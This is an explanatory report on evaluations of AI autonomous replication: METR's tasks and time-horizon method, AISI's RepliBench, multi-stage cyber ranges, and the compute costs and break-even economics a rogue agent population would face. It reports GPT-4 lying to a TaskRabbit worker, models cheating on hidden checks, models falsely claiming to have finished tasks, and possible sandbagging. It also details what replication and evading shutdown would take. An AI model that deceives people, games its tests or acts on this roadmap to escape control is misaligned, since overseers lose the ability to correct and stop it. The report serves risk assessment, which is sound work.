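METR has tested AI models for signs of autonomous replication since early 2023, when it was called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit. At first it gave agents some of the tasks a replicating AI would have to do. It later switched to measuring how long a software task an agent can complete, and has used the results to judge whether the underlying model could plausibly replicate. The newer method gives more precise numbers but measures replication less directly.

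### GPT-4 and the hired worker

OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In one of METR's tests, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked, apparently half-jokingly, whether GPT-4 was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

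GPT-4 had human help in manipulating the stranger, though many people thought it had acted alone. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical essay by a layperson who had read METR's six-page record of the episode, explains that GPT-4 could pay someone despite being unable to get past a CAPTCHA because METR had supplied what it needed. GPT-4 also had no working web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands on the website by hand.

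GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, which was striking for a model in 2023, but METR's help covered most of what makes replication hard. Without that help, the agent would first have had to earn the money, open the account and operate the website. METR published more about its tests of GPT-4 and Claude on 17 March 2023 and judged that neither model could yet replicate autonomously.

### The twelve tasks

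METR then ran a more systematic experiment, which Kinniment and colleagues describe in the paper that introduced the term ARA. They built four agents, one from Claude and three from GPT-4, one of which used a pre-release version. Three of the four agents had the same simple scaffold, while the fourth could delegate parts of its work to language-model assistants.

The agents attempted twelve tasks that varied widely in difficulty. One of the easiest was to find a password in a text file on the agent's own computer. The script for restarting a stopped scaffold, mentioned earlier, was another of the twelve. Among the hardest were copying the agent to a new server rented from Amazon, obtaining a particular person's login details by phishing, and fine-tuning GPT-J to handle longer texts.

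People judged whether an agent had succeeded, because a program could not easily have scored such varied work. Human scoring allowed METR to use open-ended tasks, but it is slow, and another team might have distinguished partial from full success differently.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They made some progress on the others, but none copied itself to the new server, obtained the login details or finished the work on GPT-J. Even a successful copy would have included only the scaffold.

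Kinniment and colleagues did not think these failures ruled out ARA in agents of the near future. They thought a model trained with a hundred times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) might be capable of it, and that the only good assurance would come from testing such a model at intermediate points in its training. They also expected that fine-tuning could make the existing models substantially better agents, even if it wasn't aimed at replication. The results were therefore closer to a lower limit on what GPT-4 and Claude could do than to an upper limit.

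Models have improved so much since then that the scores are now only of historical interest. The warning about the next generation is still relevant because it pointed to a weakness in the method.

### Why METR changed its approach

A list of twelve tasks is a poor tool for forecasting. An agent that fails the five hardest gets the same score whether it is one small improvement or several years away from passing them. The score can also depend on things that have little to do with the model, such as whether a website has redesigned its sign-up page. To project a trend to future models, METR needed a measure that rose fairly steadily as models improved.

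General autonomy also matters for dangers other than replication. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR uses one measure to assess two developments it regards as precursors to an AI takeover. One is AI systems making AI researchers more than ten times faster. The other is "rogue replication", which METR defines as the ability to acquire the resources needed to operate independently of humans, maintain them, and evade shutdown. This definition is stricter than the 2023 definition of ARA because the system must keep its resources while people try to take them away.

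The change had a cost. METR's newer tests do not ask an agent to copy itself or earn money, so any conclusion about replication has to be an inference. (The UK AI Security Institute kept testing replication skills directly, with a collection of tasks called RepliBench.)

### How the time horizon works

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR first finds out how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by timing contractors. It then has an agent attempt the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write the curve is:

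P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which the same curve gives an 80 per cent chance of success.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, on the assumption that work which takes people longer is generally harder for an agent too. The agent itself might finish in ten minutes, or run all day and fail.

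By November 2025, METR was using 170 tasks, including some in general software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of about 30 minutes. These estimates are rough, and METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for the 50 per cent horizon ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

### What the horizon implies about replication

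Keeping a population of copies running would take a lot of software work, including some long tasks. METR's examples of tasks that would take an expert more than 20 hours include setting up inference that survives hardware failures. A rogue AI whose copies ran on rented or seized machines would probably need something like this, since such machines can become unavailable without notice. A model that usually fails at tasks of that length in a tidy test seems unlikely to manage a population of copies in less favourable conditions.

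The inference from a long horizon to an ability to replicate is much weaker. A long horizon shows that a model is good at the kinds of work METR tests, and most of that work has clearer instructions than replication would, and success that a program can usually check. After a randomised trial of how AI tools affected experienced programmers, METR ran an agent by itself on a small set of the real software tasks from that trial. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the agent's code often passed all the automatic checks but very rarely passed a manual review. METR has also pointed out that agents which could solve many hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

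The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that the gap is widening. He cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, where the work is messier and agents can handle only much shorter tasks. He reports that the length of real OpenAI tasks that agents could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. His argument is about research and leaves out most data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail. But opening accounts, finding customers and dealing with suspicious hosting companies are at least as messy as research, so his criticism probably applies to replication too.

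Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. A software horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would correspond to about one and a half to four minutes of visual computer use. An agent that can do everything through a command line avoids this problem, but one that has to fill in web forms may not. METR also mentions an OpenAI test in which the price of a software job did not correlate with a model's success at it, which makes it harder to predict an agent's earnings from its time horizon.

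A rogue AI would also face opponents who respond to its actions, whereas a coding task stays the same while an agent works on it. For example, a fraud team that notices an odd payment may close the account and look for others like it. METR expects an agent in such conditions to need "significant robustness and reliability" at operations much more complex than those METR tests.

Using a 50 per cent success rate makes the horizon harder to interpret, because the success rate an agent needs depends on the consequences of failure. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's two horizons lie on one logistic curve, it would succeed 95 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about four and a half minutes. That figure is more relevant for steps where a single mistake could lose the agent its server or its money. Where failure does little harm and the agent can try again, a 10 per cent chance may be enough, and the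 same curve puts the corresponding task length at about 39 hours. Both figures extrapolate well beyond the part of the curve that METR's data support best. Still, they show why a horizon is not a strict upper limit on what many persistent copies could achieve, even though most of the other problems with it suggest that it overstates what an agent could do.

### The verdicts on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

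METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was very unlikely to lead to rogue replication unless the trend changed dramatically or there was a major change in how the models worked or what they could access. It considered future models as well because a developer can use a model internally, and lose control of it, before releasing it.

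A low score is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well. METR therefore had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning, and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though the review found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about things METR could not observe, such as whether GPT-5's training might have made the results misleading.

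The November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max explains the reasoning in more detail. METR estimated how quickly the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing and projected the new model's horizon forward. It allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using a similar model internally for some time, and it took a value near the top of the projected range at each date. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, a level it still considered too low for rogue replication or for automating AI research.

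METR argued that even on the aggressive projection, agents would probably fail more than half the time at tasks that take an expert over 20 hours, and they would still fail more than one time in five at some day-long tasks. They would presumably do worse in the real world, with people trying to catch them. METR concluded that rogue replication by models on the existing trend looked "very unlikely" over the following six months.

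METR checked whether it might have underestimated the model. Counting cheating as success raised the horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes, and leaving out seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Other scaffolds seemed to do worse than METR's own. METR also gave each attempt a budget of 32 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, but those beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly. These results are good reasons to think the measurement was roughly right for the tasks tested.

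METR said that a horizon below 20 hours was not enough for replication, but it did not say what horizon would be. Exceeding 20 hours therefore removes one argument that a model is safe, but does not show that the model can replicate. METR had not verified OpenAI's assurances, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication.

### Where the measure ran out

If an agent completes nearly every task in a test, its time horizon is probably longer than the longest tasks, but the test cannot show by how much. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. That was still few tasks on which to base estimates for the strongest models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page tracking the results, warns that measurements above 16 hours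 are unreliable with this suite.

The human times are also uncertain, which matters most near the upper end. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the strongest models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, but it could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. A reported horizon of 12 hours might therefore be about eight hours, or even just under five.

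Cheating then made the problem much worse. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had caught cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same kind of scaffold. In some attempts, the model exploited flaws in the test environment to learn about hidden checks or to find the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

- counting attempts with cheating as failures, its usual practice, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours;
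- discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours;
- counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. The usual method put the model below the 20-hour mark from the previous November, but its confidence interval extended to twice that mark, and the other two methods put the model well above it. The simple argument that the model's time horizon was too short for replication no longer held.

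It is also unclear how testers should treat cheating when testing for replication. METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring software skills, because an agent that finds the answer in a hidden file hasn't written the program. But a rogue agent would not be bound by a task's rules, and finding unintended ways around obstacles could help it. Counting every such attempt as a failure might therefore hide a relevant skill, though counting them all as successes would be worse, since a flaw in METR's test environment will not help an agent pay for a server.

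METR based its overall assessment on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It inferred that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. METR gave no separate verdict on rogue replication this time, but it considered current models' limited capability a more important barrier to catastrophic loss of control than good alignment.

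METR released a new version of the chart in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

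METR chose these tasks to study the automation of AI research, so they are only loosely related to replication. But they are relevant to noticing that a strategy is failing and choosing a better one, which is the part of ARA that the older software tasks covered least. An agent would have to notice without an automatic check that its business is about to lose money or that a hosting company has become suspicious. A model that is excellent at installing copies of itself could still be poor at deciding where to put them.

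### Agents inside AI companies

METR also studied agents that AI companies were already using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The report is about rogue deployments, which METR describes as groups of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that the agents were plausibly able to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible over the following months.

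This supports the distinction between starting and lasting, but it does not settle how agents would fare outside. Getting started there would take more work, but no single opponent would own every machine the agents ran on. The assessment also predates the July attack on Hugging Face, which METR later helped investigate.

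## The UK AI Security Institute's tests

After METR turned to time horizons, the most detailed direct tests of replication skills came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In April 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues published *RepliBench*, a benchmark that splits autonomous replication into 86 tasks and tests a model on each separately. The scores show fairly clearly which parts of replication a model can do, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it could do all of them in a row.

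### How RepliBench divides up replication

AISI adapted fault tree analysis, a method that engineers use to work out how a machine might fail. They start with the failure, ask what would have to happen first, and ask the same about each answer until they reach events small enough to examine. AISI started with an AI agent replicating across the internet and arrived at four abilities:

- obtaining resources, meaning the money or computing power to run new copies;
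- obtaining weights, meaning getting the model's own weights out of a guarded environment;
- replicating onto compute, meaning installing a working copy on a new system;
- persisting there, meaning keeping access to the machines and avoiding human control for long periods.

Unlike METR's definition of ARA, this list includes exfiltration, but it has no separate entry for abandoning a failing strategy.

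The four abilities break down into 20 families of tasks, and the web page for AISI's *RepliBench* describes some of them. In one, the agent has to open an account with Amazon's cloud service and pass the email and text-message checks. In another, it has to use an invented identity to pass a simple "know your customer" (KYC) check, the kind of identity check that banks make. In a third, it has to move weights to another server past security measures of varying strength. In "recursive replication", which comes closest to the whole problem, the agent has to set up a copy of itself on another machine, including its weights and scaffold, and the copy then has to do the same.

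AISI ran the tests in a sandbox and, where possible, replaced outside services such as cloud providers and payment processors with simulations. This protected real companies and gave every model the same conditions, but it made the tasks less realistic. For example, a simulated cloud provider won't ask a new customer difficult questions unless someone has programmed it to. Models also tried to persuade simulated people to give them money, and these may have been easier or harder to fool than real people.

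### Ten tries at each task

RepliBench's main score is pass@10, the probability that a model succeeds at least once in ten tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

A model with a 20 per cent chance of success on each try will fail all ten tries about 11 per cent of the time, so its pass@10 is about 89 per cent. Anyone who saw only that score might think the model had nearly mastered a task it fails four times out of five. A model can reach a pass@10 of 50 per cent by succeeding on only 6.7 per cent of tries, or one in fifteen.

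Whether allowing ten tries is too generous depends on the task. An agent that sets up a rented server badly can usually delete it and start again, so ten tries are reasonable. An agent that fails to steal its weights may alert the developer's security team, and it would not get nine more tries on the same terms. Outside a test, an agent also has to recognise which try worked, because there is no scoring to do this for it.

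### What the models could do in early 2025

*RepliBench* reports results for five models. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only 9 when considering just the hardest variants.

The models did best on tasks with well-defined interfaces. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, rent machines of a suitable size and handle cryptocurrency transactions. They could also write programs that spread themselves, and get model weights out of an environment with simple security. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money.

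All the models failed the identity check. Their fake documents were mostly crude, and AISI concluded that without human help the models would have great difficulty using the traditional financial system. They also struggled to set up agents that would keep running reliably, and to get weights past more realistic defences. Black and colleagues judged that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that the ability could soon emerge if models improved in these areas or had human help.

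A score of 15 families out of 20 is compatible with either a negligible or a serious risk of replication, depending on how many tries a model gets at each task, so it should not be read as three-quarters of the way there. Suppose that replication needed one task from each of the four areas, and that a model had a pass@10 of exactly 50 per cent on all four. It would complete the set about once in 50,000 runs with one try at each task, and once in sixteen with ten tries at each.

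### The rise from 5 to 60 per cent

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives success rates on a selection of 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

These are average success rates over ten repeats of each task, so they show how often a model succeeds in a single try. A score of 60 per cent is therefore more impressive than the same figure for pass@10. It cannot be compared directly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 families out of 20, because both the measure and the selection of tasks are different.

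For the third quarter of 2025, AISI also gives the top score in each area, which was 84 per cent for obtaining compute, 80 per cent for obtaining weights, 46 per cent for replicating onto compute and 70 per cent for persisting there. It says the models do best at the early stages and struggle at the later ones. The replication score fits that description better than the persistence score does, although each figure is the best of five models and the others may have done much worse at persisting. A high score for persistence is also easy to over-interpret. In one of the tasks, the model has to follow a fixed specification to build software that controls a network of machines. This tests whether it can write the software, not whether it would still have the machines a month later.

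AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected. It had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously attempting to replicate.

AISI does not appear to have published RepliBench scores for any model released after October 2025, so the public figures are over a year old and probably understate what later models can do. AISI may well have unpublished scores, since its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Replication skills may also no longer be limited to closed models. The Trends Report put openly available models between four and eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on the benchmark. If the same gap applied to replication skills, open models would have reached the 60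 per cent level by early 2026.

### What a failed task rules out

AISI designed RepliBench partly to support "inability" arguments, which are arguments that a model is safe because it can't cause the harm in question. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers can justify the safety of their systems, lists what such an argument needs. The testers have to be about as good at thinking of dangerous strategies as the model and its users would be. They have to choose tasks that all of those strategies depend on. The model has to fail these tasks even after being fine-tuned to pass them, and the fine-tuning has to be good enough to bring out whatever ability the model has. The model also has to remain unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use.

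RepliBench meets these conditions only in part. An agent running on seized machines does not need a bank account, so it does not have to pass the identity check that every model failed. An agent built on an open-weight model does not need to steal its weights, because they are already public. A model could therefore fail both kinds of test and still be able to replicate.

AISI acknowledges this by saying only that models which cannot perform all the tasks probably cannot replicate "under the model we are considering", meaning its own account of how replication would happen. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with cyberattacks, recommends looking for the easiest ways a model could cause harm and testing those. By that standard, a model's failure at the hardest of AISI's tasks is reassuring only if there is no easier way to replicate that avoids that task.

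Results also depend on elicitation, which is how hard the testers try to get the best out of the model. AISI says it often cannot fine-tune the models it tests, does not always build a special scaffold for them and does not give them as much computing power as they could use. In AISI's tests of cyber skills, two weeks of work on one model's scaffold raised the model's score by nearly ten percentage points. The improved scaffold also needed about 13 per cent as many tokens to reach the same level of performance.

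Some failures in RepliBench had little to do with skill. Models claimed to have finished tasks without having done anything, skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, or stopped early despite instructions to continue. Some noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. In its 2023 tests, METR had replaced refusals by hand to keep them out of its results. When a refusal counts as a failure, the score depends on willingness as well as ability, and fine-tuning the model to stop refusing could raise the score considerably.

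A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from its tests and found no case of a model reasoning openly about underperforming. In a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. These results are mildly reassuring about models up to 2025. But AISI's experiments also showed that such monitors become less accurate as tasks get harder, partly because they confuse deliberate failures with honest mistakes.

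Even a sound argument that AI models lack a dangerous ability can soon become outdated. The identity check looked like the firmest barrier in AISI's tests, but AISI expected the next models to score substantially better on it because better image generators had come out since the test.

The results from April 2025 were good evidence that the models of the time could not have replicated by themselves through ordinary banks and cloud companies. They were weaker evidence about other routes and cannot rule out much about models released since.

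### From the parts to the whole

AISI says a model that passed every task would not necessarily be able to replicate. The simplest reason is that errors accumulate. For example, if replication takes ten steps and any failure ends the run, an agent that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time will complete about 35 per cent of runs (0.9^10).

Failures often don't end the run, however. If the agent notices that a step has failed and can try it once more, with the same chance of success, it will get through that step 99 per cent of the time and through all ten 90 per cent of the time. The result depends heavily on how many mistakes it can put right:

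| After a failed step | Chance of passing each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends | 90% | 35% |
| The agent repairs half of its failures | 95% | 60% |
| The agent gets a second try at seven steps, but not at the other three | 99% for seven, 90% for three | 68% |
| The agent gets a second try at every step | 99% | 90% |

Starting over also raises the chance of success. If each attempt has a 35 per cent chance of succeeding, three independent attempts have a 73 per cent chance of at least one success.

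In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR compared failed runs by different generations of models. Newer models were much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while older ones tended to repeat the action that had failed. But an agent must notice a mistake to recover from it, and METR found that agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback.

### Whether the risk of failure is constant

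Multiplying the same number ten times assumes that the agent is equally likely to fail at every step. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents behave roughly this way. Each agent would then have a half-life, which is the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that it completes 50 per cent of the time. Under this assumption, an agent's 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. In METR's data, it was between a quarter and a sixth.

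Ord later withdrew the idea, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports, because the risk of failure seemed to decline as a task went on. Researchers describe this with a Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here *S(t)* is the chance that the agent is still on course after a task length *t*, and *s* sets the scale. When *κ* is 1, the risk of going off course is constant, and when *κ* is below 1, it falls over time. Estimates of *κ* for the best models range from 0.6 to 0.9. In that range, an agent with a 90 per cent chance of passing the first of ten equally long steps would have between a 43 and a 66 per cent chance of completing all ten, compared with 35 per cent if the risk were constant.

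*Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that this curve, which seems to favour a rogue agent, could appear even if the risk of failure at each step never fell within a run. Suppose that half of all networks are easy and the agent passes each step there 99 per cent of the time, while in the other half it passes only 81 per cent of the time. Its average on a single step is 90 per cent, and it completes all ten steps in about 51 per cent of runs. The runs that get far are mostly those in easy networks, so the average failure rate falls at later steps.

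If the risk really falls during a run, an agent that has survived the first few steps is likely to finish. If instead some networks are simply harder than others, an agent on a hard one gains little by persevering and a lot by moving to another, and defenders gain a lot by making more networks hard. Testers can distinguish the two explanations by running the same task many times, but not by plotting one success rate for each of many different tasks.

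Short component tests may miss failures that appear only in longer tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured how performance declined with task length in 36 combinations of model and task. In 28 of them, success fell by a roughly constant proportion with each increase in length, much as a constant risk of failure would predict. In the others, strong models succeeded almost every time up to a certain length, after which their success rate dropped sharply.

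### What separate tests leave out

The product of the four top scores from the third quarter of 2025, about 22 per cent, is not the chance that any AI system would replicate. The scores may belong to different models, and each is an average over tasks, some of which a real agent might avoid or have to repeat.

Separate tests also give an agent a clean start. It can pass the test on installing a copy even if it could not have rented the server. In a continuous run, it would have to deal with the results of its earlier decisions, such as a machine with too little memory or an account about to run out of money. It would also have to decide what to do next, whereas a test has already broken the problem into tasks. RepliBench's 86 tasks do not cover these difficulties, so a model could pass every task and still get stuck in a continuous run.

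Only an end-to-end test, in which one agent carries out the whole sequence, can show whether the agent manages these transitions. AISI listed such tests in realistic security environments as future work, and said they were hard to build because real systems are complex.

### Long sequences in 2026

AISI has also tested another kind of long sequence, in which an agent attacks a simulated network, called a cyber range, in many stages. In the Trends Report, AISI wrote that models still struggled with these challenges. It had tested the first three of one range's nine stages separately, and success rates were low on the second and third.

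Within months, models were completing entire ranges. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. If all the steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, these results would mean success rates of about 98.4 and 96.3 per cent per step. Over 32 steps, that difference of about two percentage points doubles the number of completed attacks. Tests of individual steps could easily miss such a small difference, so the ability to complete a whole attack may seem to appear suddenly even if a model's skills improve gradually.

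The number of steps in a task is a poor guide to its difficulty. Mythos Preview completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in only three of ten attempts, which would mean a success rate of about 84 per cent per step if each step were equally likely to succeed. Estimating the chance of replication by counting steps therefore relies on a large assumption about how hard the steps are.

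AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Zero Energy had stronger security than The Last Ones, which represented a small, weakly defended network, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the public versions would not necessarily solve the range.

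These results seriously weaken the argument that agents make too many errors to complete a long sequence of steps. They are most relevant to an agent that takes over machines, since the whole task was to break into a network. They provide little evidence about whether an agent could earn money or pass an identity check. An attack on a range also ends when the agent reaches its target, whereas a replicating agent would then have to install a copy of itself and keep it running.

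## What a copy costs to run and whether it could rent the compute

A rogue agent that rents its computers has to earn at least enough to cover the rent. The rent depends mainly on the model's size, because the weights have to fit in GPU memory. In late 2026, a machine that could run a small open-weight model cost about $50 a day, and a server for one of the largest cost about $1,000 a day. Ordinary firms pay either price without difficulty, but a rogue agent would also have to replace the machines it lost and find providers willing to accept it as a customer.

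### How much memory a copy needs

Multiplying the number of weights by the bytes that store each one gives only part of the memory a copy needs. A running model also keeps a record of the text it has read so far, called the KV cache, which grows with every token. The software company Lushbinary gives the full sum:

memory = weights + KV cache + overhead

Lushbinary says counting only the weights when estimating memory needs is a common and costly mistake. Agents also need a large cache, because the scaffold sends the model the whole history of the task at every step.

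Take Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 27 billion weights (also called parameters), which take up 54 GB at two bytes each. The size of its cache follows from the design described on Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF*. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers keep a record that grows with the text. For each token, each of these layers stores two sets of numbers, and each set has four groups of 256. At two bytes per number, that makes:

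2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token

The model's context window holds up to 262,144 tokens, and filling it would take 17 GB of cache. The weights and cache would then need 71 GB together, leaving about 9 GB of an 80 GB GPU for overhead.

One 80 GB GPU can be enough to run this version, though the fit is tight. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Palisade's self-copying experiment, describes running Qwen3.6-27B on a single 80 GB A100. The blog post *Running Qwen3.5-27B Multimodal on a Single A100 GPU* describes doing the same with the model's predecessor, at two bytes per weight. The setup guide for vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends more memory for this version, either one 141 GB GPU or two 80 GB ones (*Qwen/Qwen3.6-27B*).

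Compression reduces the requirement further. vLLM lists a single 40 GB GPU at one byte per weight and a single 24 GB GPU at half a byte, which is as much memory as a high-end gaming card has. However, heavy compression can make a model less reliable, and small losses in reliability add up over a long task.

GLM-5.2, the model that completed the whole replication cycle in Anthropic's experiment, is much larger. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* lists 744 billion weights, of which the model uses about 40 billion for any one token. Using only some of the weights makes the model faster but doesn't save memory, since nobody can predict which weights the next token will need. At one byte each, the weights should take 744 GB. The actual file is 755 GB, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8*, a page for a compressed version.

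vLLM's *zai-org/GLM-5.2* recommends a server with eight H200 GPUs, each with 141 GB of memory. Together they have 1,128 GB, which leaves about 370 GB for cache and overhead, enough for about 500,000 tokens. At two bytes per weight, the model would need 1,488 GB for its weights alone and would not fit on the server. The half-byte version takes up only 368 GB, and its publishers report no measurable loss of quality. Judging by memory alone, it would fit on four H200s, halving the rent.

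Measurements by the hosting company Vultr support these estimates. Vultr ran GLM-5, an earlier model of the same size, on a server with eight GPUs, and the weights took up about 96 GB on each, or 768 GB in all.

One loaded model can serve several agents at once. If each agent needed 50,000 tokens of history, ten could share the cache on the GLM-5.2 server. They would also share the server's speed, and all ten would stop if the host closed the account. Below, a "copy" means one loaded model with its scaffold, however many agents it serves.

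### What the machines cost

Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing*, the price list of a specialist GPU provider, gave $2.09 an hour as the cheapest rate for an 80 GB A100 in early December 2026. That is $50 a day. An H200 cost $5.29 an hour, so eight of them would cost $42.32 an hour, or $1,016 a day. (This simply multiplies the single-GPU rate by eight.)

Other providers' prices vary a good deal. *Vast.ai GPU Pricing 2026* (Peterson, 2026), a comparison written for the provider Thunder Compute, lists that company's A100 price as $1.09 an hour, about half of Runpod's. Large clouds tend to cost more. The Miami Herald reports that Amazon's cloud service, AWS, set its July rate for reserved H200s in the United States at $6.865 per GPU an hour, which comes to $1,318 a day for an eight-GPU server.

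The strongest closed models may be larger still. A model with ten trillion weights, at half a byte per weight, would take up 5 terabytes and need at least five of these eight-GPU servers. Renting them would cost about $5,000 a day. The servers would also need fast connections between them, which would rule out many of the cheapest machines.

These prices can change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a surge in demand for GPUs in early 2026 and a 40 per cent rise in rents for the H100, a popular 80 GB model. According to Vast.ai's *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?* (2026), which lists competitors' prices, Runpod charged $2.99 an hour for one type of H100 in July. By December, Runpod's own price list showed $4.39 for the same type, 47 per cent more.

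A rogue population would have to pay these rent increases or lose its machines to customers who could. Rents rose because other people had found profitable uses for AI, so an agent doing the same work might also be earning more. But it would owe the higher rent immediately, and its income would depend on how much competition it faced.

### The break-even condition

Rent is not the only cost, because a population must also replace the copies it loses. Suppose that each copy earns *y* dollars a day and costs *c* dollars a day to run. A fraction *d* of the copies disappears each day, and setting up a replacement costs *S* dollars. A population of *N* copies then has a daily surplus of N(y − c) and needs dN replacements, which cost dNS. Dividing both sides by *N* gives the condition for holding steady:

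y − c = dS

The population can grow if *y − c* is larger than *dS*. If *y − c* is smaller, the population shrinks unless it has savings or another source of money.

If, for example, rent is $36 a day, 10 per cent of copies disappear each day, and a replacement costs $100, each copy must earn 36 + 0.1 × 100 = $46 a day. The extra $10 pays for a successor, since a copy lasts ten days on average. The rent is based on an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, which is between Thunder Compute's and Runpod's prices for an A100. The other two figures are illustrative guesses, because investigators have not found a rogue population in which to measure them.

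*S* includes the technical work of installing a model, failed attempts to open an account, rent paid before the new copy starts earning, and any prepaid money the provider keeps when it closes an account. For an open-weight model, downloading the weights again adds little. Storing a spare copy of GLM-5.2 would cost about $53 a month at Runpod's network storage rate, though the provider could close the storage account too.

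If the population spends its whole surplus on new copies and can always find machines, its daily growth rate is:

g = (y − c)/S − d

In the example, if each copy earns $56 a day instead of $46, the population grows by 10 per cent a day and doubles in about a week. At $41, it shrinks by 5 per cent a day and halves in two weeks. A difference of a few dollars a day in income or rent therefore decides whether the population spreads or dies out. If rents rose by 40 per cent, as H100 rents did in early 2026, a copy that earned $46 a day would pay $50.40 in rent and lose money even before paying for replacements.

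With the same assumptions about losses and replacements, the Runpod prices give these results:

| Model | GPUs and total price per hour | Rent per day | Income needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, half a byte per weight | One 24 GB A5000, $0.27 | $6 | $16 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, one byte per weight | One 48 GB L40S, $1.09 | $26 | $36 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, two bytes per weight | One 80 GB A100, $2.09 | $50 | $60 |
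| GLM-5.2, one byte per weight | Eight 141 GB H200s, $42.32 | $1,016 | $1,026 |

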